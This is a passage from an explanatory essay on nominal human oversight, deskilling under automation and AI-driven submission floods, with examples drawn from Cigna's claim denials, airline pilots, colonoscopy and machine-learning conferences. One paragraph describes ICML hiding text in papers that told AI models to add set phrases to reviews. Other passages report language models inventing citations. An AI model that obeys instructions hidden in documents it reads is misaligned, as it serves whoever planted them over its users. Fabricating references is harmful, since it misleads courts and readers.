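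In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required signers to have personal knowledge of what they swore to. It also prohibited volume-based pay that encouraged haste, which was one cause of signing without review.

### Batch denials at Cigna

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna met that requirement with a system called PXDX. A computer checked each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. It sent mismatches to Cigna's doctors, who signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files.

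Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. At that speed, her denials would have taken about 40 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

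Cigna could have handled the volume of claims without doing this. Before it put a procedure on the list, it often paid every claim for that procedure without review, because examining a claim cost more than paying it. In a 2014 presentation, Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. A normal denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the file, could cost a few hundred dollars, so denying these claims saved money only if nobody examined them.

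Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, defended it as a cheap way to refuse unnecessary or even harmful care that Cigna had a right not to cover. The list may well have been right about most claims, but appeals would be a poor way to find out, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

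Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and affected payment only after patients had received care. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. These come from journalists' reading of company documents, and no court has tested them at trial. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over PXDX to proceed.

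### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and policing. Ordinary code review generally falls outside these rules. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

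These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts.

The requirement of authority is strong because it excludes an overseer whose manager can ignore her. The reference to automation bias is weaker. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that awareness does too little to address causes such as the system's design and the setting in which people use it. Gan and Gan add that the Act doesn't specify how an organisation should maintain or verify its overseers' competence.

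An older European law already applies to some nominal reviews. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect people. Regulators say in their guidance that token human involvement does not exempt a decision, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

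A law can also specify what the reviewer must look at. Since 2025, California has required doctors and other qualified professionals to consider the patient's own history and circumstances when they decide whether care is medically necessary. Regulators can check whether the reviewer opened the file, which is easier than proving what she was thinking.

### Does naming an overseer add control?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system and then blame the person overseeing it. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the plan for overseeing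 it works.

M. C. Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone", because they shield the technology and the company behind it from responsibility, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The charge had some basis, since she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one and left her to monitor a car that rarely required her to intervene, and complacency is most likely under those conditions.

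According to the NTSB, Boeing's head of quality told reporters in June 2024 that the "move crew", who prepare airplanes to leave the factory, had closed the door plug before the accident. At a later hearing, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed it.

Defenders of human oversight can answer that a person named as responsible has a reason to refuse work she can't check properly, that someone affected by a bad decision needs a person who can reverse it, and that the law can hold the company responsible too. These are good arguments for oversight when the overseer can realistically refuse work, but they don't help one who would lose her job for slowing the queue.

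One problem with Green's proposal is that an agency waiting for proof may keep using human decision-makers who are worse than the algorithm. It would be fairer to hold both to the same standard and test how many errors each arrangement catches. An agency that can't show that its overseers catch more errors than chance would should not present them as a safeguard.

### Testing whether anyone is looking

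Planting known defects is the most direct test, and a few can expose a reviewer who has stopped looking. Someone who catches half of all defects would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time. Measuring a reviewer's detection rate accurately takes far more planted defects. Gan and Gan argue that such tests can also reveal automation bias. A team could plant errors that its AI reviewer is known to miss, then compare how many of them human reviewers catch with and without seeing the AI's verdict.

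The evidence that planting defects also improves detection is encouraging but mostly comes from visual search. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe's group, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards. Somebody has to remove planted defects from software or medical claims before they cause harm. Reviewers should also know that tests take place. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately faulty code without telling the maintainers.

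### Changing the reviewer's task

Workload caps, like the limit on cervical smears, give reviewers time to examine items carefully but don't ensure that they do. A cap would have made Cigna's batches illegal, and GMAC would have needed many more signers. But a reviewer can satisfy a minimum time per item by leaving the file open and doing something else. A large part of a cap's value is that managers must decide what happens to the items above it.

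Having to write down reasons can make people check more carefully if they expect somebody to read them. Skitka's team found in 2000 that participants who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. But the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that it is risky to demand explanations only from people who disagree with the machine. A better rule is to ask for one specific observation with every decision, such as the input a reviewer tried or the page of the medical record that settled a claim. Stock phrases defeat the purpose, and so do explanations written by an AI system, which can supply a plausible reason even when no person made the decision.

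Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Ujué Agudo and colleagues found in 2024 that wrong AI advice reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before deciding. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but people liked those designs least. People can also become attached to their first answer. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022, those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

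Having reviewers judge items before they see the machine's verdict also gives up most of the time the machine was supposed to save. An organisation could use this method for serious decisions and a random sample of the rest. If reviewers reject 6% of the sampled items when they judge alone but only 1% when they see the machine's approval first, they may be deferring to the machine. Someone would still have to examine the disagreements, since some of the extra rejections could be false alarms.

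Giving reviewers the authority to halt work has less experimental evidence behind it. Toyota's practice suggests that it can succeed, but Toyota also changed how managers responded when someone stopped the line. Boeing's employees filed 35 reports about the removals instruction between January 2019 and April 2024. Most of the employees the NTSB interviewed were comfortable raising concerns with their managers, though a few doubted that a report would achieve anything or feared that it would reflect badly on them. A reviewer with real authority can hold an item until someone resolves her concern, and doesn't lose pay or standing if the concern is mistaken.

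Some organisations won't pay for any of this. In *Code review is theater now*, Bristowe argues that software teams should stop relying on human approval to catch bugs and put their requirements into automated checks instead. His employer, Octopus Deploy, sells software for releasing code. Still, if a team has already stopped reading the changes it approves, removing the approval step loses very little checking. It also stops customers and colleagues from relying on a review that didn't happen.

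## How the people who check lose their skill

Even a careful reviewer has to be able to recognise a defect, and automation can take that ability away. Suppose the workshop buys a machine that inspects every item, and the inspector spends two years watching it. Then the machine breaks down, and her manager asks her to inspect by hand again. Even if she is willing and has plenty of time, she may catch far fewer than the 80% of defects she used to.

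### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this happens. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over the controls and people stayed on to deal with emergencies. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
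2. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again.
3. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
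4. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong. She therefore needs more skill than on an ordinary day, but has less than she used to.

The most reliable machines may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems. An alarm can relieve them of the task, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure attention either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person may have no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right. This last problem is less serious in code review, where a reviewer can often run the program to check it.

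Deskilling can mean losing a skill or never learning it. The workshop's inspector once knew how to spot a hairline crack but has lost the skill, while a colleague who joined after the machine arrived never learned it. A refresher course may be enough for the inspector, but her colleague has to be taught from the beginning. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

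People can also keep their skill but lose track of the situation. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A skilled programmer called at night to repair a service has no such feel for the code if AI agents have rewritten half of it. Time to read the code would help her more than further practice at finding bugs.

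### Machine tools and the deskilling debate

Bainbridge treated lost skill as a side effect of automation, but Harry Braverman had argued in his 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* that managers often intended it. In his view, they separate planning from execution, as Taylor had recommended, so that they can hire cheaper workers and control how those workers do their jobs.

One of his main examples was the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following a coded program. A skilled machinist used to read the drawing, plan the cuts, set up the machine and adjust it by feel. With numerical control, a programmer in an office can do the planning, and someone with much less training can load the metal and watch.

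This happened in some factories, but researchers who compared plants found that skill rose in others. Bryn Jones reported in 1982 that jobs on these machines varied widely between five British plants, depending on their products, management, unions and local labour supply. In 1983, Gert Hartmann and colleagues found that West German firms let machinists write or change programs more often than British firms, which tended to keep programming in a separate department. In a survey of American plants published in 1990, Maryellen Kelley found that small, simply organised firms offered production workers the best chance of learning to program.

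The length of production runs is part of the reason. A factory that makes the same part for months needs a new program only occasionally, so an office can write it. A factory that changes parts every day saves time if the person at the machine can correct the program herself. Having machinists who already understand the work also helps, and many German firms had them because of their apprenticeship system.

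These comparisons are strong evidence against the idea that a technology has one fixed effect on skill, but weaker evidence against Braverman's account of what managers want, since a firm can let machinists program for a while and move the work to an office later. They also mostly describe what people's jobs involved rather than test what they could still do when the machine failed. Researchers have tested this more directly with airline pilots.

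### Airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. The pilots could still steer quite well. With both the autopilot and the steering guidance display switched off, they went off course in 1 of 48 assignments on arrival, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying that way.

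The pilots did worse at tasks that required thinking. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival and approach without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point where a pilot must abandon a landing. In another test, the researchers disabled the warning system and made one altimeter give a wrong reading. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but five didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

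Casner told the news service Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bicycle, which people keep once they have learned them well. Reviewing code is much more like navigation and fault-finding, so reviewers can't count on keeping their skill in the same way.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that closely following what the automation does may preserve navigation skill, but attentive pilots may also just be better navigators. The study had no earlier tests for comparison, so it can't show how much skill each pilot had lost. However, all 16 said they had once had considerable practice with the older navigation equipment.

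Other studies suggest that hand-flying skills fade too. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers flying a landing approach without automation. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours but had made only about 3 landings in the past month, compared with 17 for the first officers. Seven captains and two first officers flew outside the limits for a pilot's licence.

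The captains were also 20 years older than the first officers on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had practised manual flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly addressed this problem by testing 126 pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. The type of fleet predicted performance best, and recent practice mattered significantly more than total experience. Aircraft type still differed between the fleets, but rank and age can't easily explain the result.

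These findings are compatible with Casner's. Haslbeck's team chose most of its pilots at random and held them to tighter limits on the approach, whereas Casner's pilots volunteered. Pilots can lose some precision and still fly well enough to keep an airplane on course. They may not know they have lost it. Haslbeck and colleagues cite *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), in which airline pilots rated their own flying higher than their performance justified. In that study, 30 pilots performed basic manoeuvres below the standard for their licence.

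### Doctors who search for polyps

A colonoscopy is a visual inspection. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she searches.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The share of these in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience.

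A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over decades, and they may have just looked less carefully on days without the AI. They may also have been working faster. The number of eligible examinations rose from 795 in the three months before the change to 1,382, with and without AI, in the three months after. If the same doctors had less time for each patient, their detection rate would probably have fallen even if the AI had never been introduced.

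*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists the season and general trends over time as other possible explanations. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths. However, advanced adenomas were rare enough that a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

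A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
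|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but most of that gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. Some doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase.

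The Norwegian result weakens the case for rapid deskilling but doesn't contradict the Polish result outright. The margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, where a less careful search may do the most harm. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it.

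Learning with AI may even help some beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results than those who had trained conventionally. They looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain much of the gap.

### Accountants and programmers

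Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported in 2023 on an accounting firm that had long used software to keep track of its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and to calculate how their value fell each year. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they could no longer do the work properly. They had trusted the results and stopped following how the software produced them, and neither they nor their managers had noticed their skill fading. One firm's experience can't show how common this is, but it shows that a loss of skill can go unnoticed for a long time while the software works.

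Programmers who use AI while learning may never gain the skill to check its work. In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, complete tasks with a code library they didn't know. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The group with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

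Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who had it write everything. They chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with. The experiment also measured learning over only about an hour, so a programmer who uses a library every day may catch up.

If AI agents write the code, programmers will spend more of their time reviewing it. This practice could plausibly make them better at checking if they read the changes closely and later learn which defects they missed. A reviewer who silently approves a change gets little practice, and she can't learn from escaped defects she never hears about. It is also unclear how well someone can judge code without regularly writing any.

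### Why a better checker can leave people worse at checking

Gan and Gan offer a model in which an organisation lets skill decline deliberately, after counting the full cost of every missed error. It uses d′, the measure of how well an inspector tells defective items from sound ones. If a person and a machine provide independent evidence about an item, the squares of their d′ values add up:

d′² = what anyone could see + trained human skill + the machine's evidence

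In their example, what anyone could see contributes 0.25, and reviewers may flag 5% of sound items. If the organisation pays for one unit of human skill, the detection rate rises from 13% to 30% without a machine, from 47% to 59% with a weak machine that contributes 2.25, and only from 99.1% to 99.4% with a strong machine that contributes 16.

Skill costs the same in all three cases, because people maintain it through training and by doing some work by hand that a machine could do faster. Without training or manual work, they lose 15% of their skill each period. An organisation with a strong machine gains little from skill while the machine works, so it spends less on maintaining that skill. The table shows what happens when the machine breaks down after long service.

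| Machine | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strong machine, people keep only 0.48 units of skill. When the machine fails, their d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73, and they miss almost four in five errors. They recover over the following periods because the organisation brings back practice and pays for more training.

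The strong machine may still be worth having. Over the long run, counting both working and broken periods, an organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strong machine and 15.0% with the weak one. But during breakdowns, it misses 41.3% with the strong machine and 23.0% with the weak one. The long-run average is therefore a poor guide if one error during a breakdown could be catastrophic. Requiring enough skill to catch at least half of all errors at any time would raise the cost of using the strong machine by about 15%.

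An organisation that bears only part of the harm will keep even less skill. With the medium machine, detection at the start of a breakdown falls from 50% to 23% if the organisation bears 30% of the harm.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration, so the 21.5% figure is not a prediction for any real team. Their argument depends mainly on whether people and machines can substitute for each other. Better machines could make a reviewer's skill more valuable if it helps her get more out of them, for instance by telling which warnings matter. An organisation could check this by testing skilled reviewers and beginners with and without the machine. If the machine raises d′² more for the skilled reviewers, the model's conclusion may not hold.

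### Who will review in ten years

Reviewers usually build their skill as beginners, by doing simple work and having someone correct their mistakes. AI does much of that work well. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting break in training the "Missing Junior Loop", though they offer a theoretical argument for it and no hiring data.

Hiring fewer beginners would take years to reduce the number of expert reviewers. Suppose a profession has 100 expert reviewers, 5% of them leave each year, and a beginner needs five years to become an expert. If firms start hiring half as many beginners, there will still be 100 experts in five years. The number will then drop to about 80 over the next ten years. If firms notice the shortage only then, they will have to wait another five years for new trainees to become experts.

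Some evidence suggests that AI has already reduced junior hiring. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, including software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 compared with less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs did not fall similarly. Also in 2025, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted generative AI then employed fewer juniors than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer.

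Other explanations include the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and an American tax change that made software development more expensive. Advertised programming jobs began to fall before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Brynjolfsson's team compared workers within the same firms, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's jobs equally. But a firm that stops growing usually stops hiring beginners first, so a general slowdown could still hurt young programmers more than their older colleagues. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in Danish records for 11 exposed occupations.

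AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring in the United States, but how much is uncertain. None of these studies measured how many competent reviewers an industry will have later. If AI shortens training, fewer beginners might be enough. A firm has little reason to consider the risk of a future shortage of reviewers, because the juniors it pays to train may leave for a competitor.

### Keeping a skill in use

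Some regulators require workers to keep in practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each quarter to keep their licence active. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary.

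Airline pilots in the United States must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. This is a low minimum. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' study averaged more than three landings in 30 days, and a quarter of them still went outside the licensing limits.

A rule can also count the wrong activity. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly positioned to determine how often pilots did so.

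A rule for AI-assisted review could require each reviewer to check a set number of changes each month without any AI comments. If the changes were a random sample of work the AI had already checked, the team would also learn what the AI misses. Gan and Gan suggest adding a regular test on cases with known answers and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The test would need to be large, because a test with 100 defective and 100 sound items can distinguish a capable reviewer from a poor one but can't reliably detect the skill a reviewer loses in a single period.

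Simulation lets people practise failures that rarely happen. Bainbridge thought operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use simulators if that was impossible. Because a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, she wanted training to teach general ways of solving problems. The pilots in Casner's study who had practised instrument failures did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. A software team that plants the same kinds of bug every month might get similarly poor results.

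Rotating people between jobs gives them practice as part of their ordinary work. *Flying the Needles* recommends moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flying more often, since short flights involve more landings. Reviewers could spend some weeks writing code or investigating failures without AI, which would also help them keep track of how the system works. They would produce less in those weeks, so a manager whose targets count merged changes would be tempted to cancel the rotation.

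Retraining people after the machine fails usually comes too late. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to help, they need to start with 1.37 times the required skill (1 ÷ 0.9³) to stay good enough until then. In the meantime, they can flag more items. In Gan and Gan's example, letting reviewers flag 20% of sound items instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% among staff whose skill weakened while working with the strong machine. This creates more false alarms for the organisation but requires no new skill.

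### When losing a skill does no harm

Very few programmers can write the numerical instructions that a processor runs, because compilers do it for them. This causes little trouble because compilers rarely make mistakes, a small group of specialists still understands them, and a team whose compiler breaks can usually wait for a repair. Keeping every programmer in practice would waste their time.

When the people who check have lost their skill, the best option is often to stop the process and wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping a process is simple and cheap. If an AI reviewer goes offline for a day, most software teams can stop merging changes and lose very little. But a hospital can't always postpone treatment, and a software team can't wait to repair a security hole that attackers are already using. Practice doesn't help with failures that happen within seconds,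 because nobody can react in time. Bainbridge thought that a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

A second check can also make human skill unnecessary, provided it doesn't share the first one's blind spots.

These arguments assume that people know when the machine has failed. An AI reviewer can keep producing confident-sounding comments after the code has changed in ways it handles badly, and a team that sees nothing wrong has no reason to stop using it. To catch the failure, the team needs someone skilled enough to notice that the comments no longer make sense, or it has to keep testing the reviewer on known defects. Otherwise, the team may learn about the failure only from its users.

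## When anyone can submit: journals, courts, open-source projects and platforms

A company that finds its AI agents writing faulty code can change their instructions or slow them down. A journal editor has no such control over the people who send her papers. She can reject a paper, but its author can send it to another journal the same afternoon without fixing anything. Several remedies that worked in factories require authority she lacks. Toyota's workers could stop the line, and the military could refuse a supplier's batches until the supplier fixed the cause of the defects.

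Courts, open-source projects and online platforms also take work from strangers. They kept up with submissions partly because a paper, a legal brief or a bug report took hours to write, and few people spent those hours on something that had no chance of succeeding.

### How effort screened out weak submissions

Suppose acceptance by a journal is worth $1,000 to an author, and preparing a paper takes $100 worth of her time. An author with a 30% chance of acceptance can expect $300, so she submits, while one with a 2% chance can expect only $20 and doesn't. If AI cuts the cost of preparing a paper to $1, both will submit. With ten weak authors for every strong one, a journal that used to receive 100 papers now receives 1,100, and only one in eleven is strong. The weak authors don't pay for the extra hours reviewers spend on their papers.

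Automation also makes it easier to keep resubmitting rejected papers. If a weak paper has a 2% chance of acceptance at each journal and the journals decide independently, an author who tries up to 50 of them has a 64% chance of getting it published.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can reveal ability. If a convincing signal takes capable people less effort than it takes others, mostly capable people will find it worth sending. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs and attach a written proposal. Employers there receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Before AI tools spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a worker's chances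 of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After AI tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers gave it much less weight.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with no written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total loss was only about 1% because the weaker workers charged less, so most of the harm fell on good workers who lost jobs.

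Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on Freelancer.com adapted after the site gave some paying members a button that wrote tailored cover letters in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who tailored their own letters got less credit for it. Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. This shift may favour established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the first five months, although that is a short time to see the effects of shutting newcomers out.

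Effort may still count when employers can recognise it. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which AI improved weaker applicants' letters most. These applicants didn't get more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

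### Conferences and preprints

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where several reviewers read each paper and an area chair weighs their reports and recommends a decision. The table gives counts for three large machine-learning conferences. Gan and Gan collected those for ICLR and NeurIPS, and those for ICML come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

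| Conference | Submissions | Area chairs | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 624 | 11.6 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 823 | 14.1 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 1,393 | 11.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 1,663 | 13.0 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 1,728 | 14.3 |

ICLR more than doubled its list of reviewers in 2025, when it began requiring authors to review. This gave it more reviewers per paper, but the rule didn't cover area chairs. Submissions rose again to 19,525 in 2026. For the 2027 conference, Hiemstra (2026) reports 60,000 submissions, more than in all previous years combined. That count is unofficial and may include papers the organisers will discard. If it is right, ICLR would need about 4,300 area chairs to keep to 14 papers each.

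ICLR notes that much of this growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, only one of which could have no author qualified to review for the conference. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded 20 papers the year before, so that limit could not have reduced the total much. The total might have risen further without the two limits, but it was still more than existing reviewers could manage.

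Some reviewers have responded to the workload by using AI to write their reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram, a company that makes AI-detection software, classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Pangram estimated that only 9% of the papers were more than half AI-written.

ICML tested the effect of banning AI in reviewing by randomly assigning papers and reviewers to one of two policies. The first prohibited language models, and the second let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. Kim and colleagues found acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5% in the two groups, with almost identical scores and reviewer confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5 to 7% longer.

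Many reviewers ignored the rules, though. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it prohibited. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of announcing a ban, but weak evidence about how AI affects reviewers' judgment. Similar acceptance rates also don't mean that either group chose the right papers. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted.

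To catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI, ICML also hid text in the papers that told AI models to put certain phrases in their reviews (Semafor, *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*). *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that ICML caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their papers, about 2% of all submissions. The hidden text probably missed many others. If 22.5% of the more than 3,200 reviewers who had preferred the ban or joined late under it used a model, that would be over 700 people, not counting anyone else assigned to the ban. The organisers also had to check about 800 flagged reviews by hand. Argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* calls this a waste of human labour and predicts that reviewers will start looking for the hidden text before they upload a paper.

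Invented references are easier to prove than AI-written judgments. The Next Web describes research that found at least one invented reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Reviewers often miss these references. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported at least 100 invented citations in about 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted the previous year. Those papers were only about 1% of the accepted total. A false citation doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but it suggests that nobody checked the references.

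ICLR (2026) used a program to look up the references in every submission. The program raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. ICLR rejected the papers confirmed to contain invented references and let authors appeal.

That much checking would be hard for arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before peer review, because it relies on volunteer moderators. It limits each author to two new submissions a month. In May 2026 it also announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of an invented reference and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. The ban covers every listed author, and afterwards a reputable venue must accept their papers before arXiv will, according to Economist Writing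 Every Day. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but warned that arXiv may be unable to police it at scale. It is too early to tell whether the ban has reduced invented references.

### Courts

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier cases, which language models sometimes invent. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over six cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about invented material. He was finding about two decisions a week before spring 2025 and two or three a day by that autumn. His total passed 1,000 in 2026.

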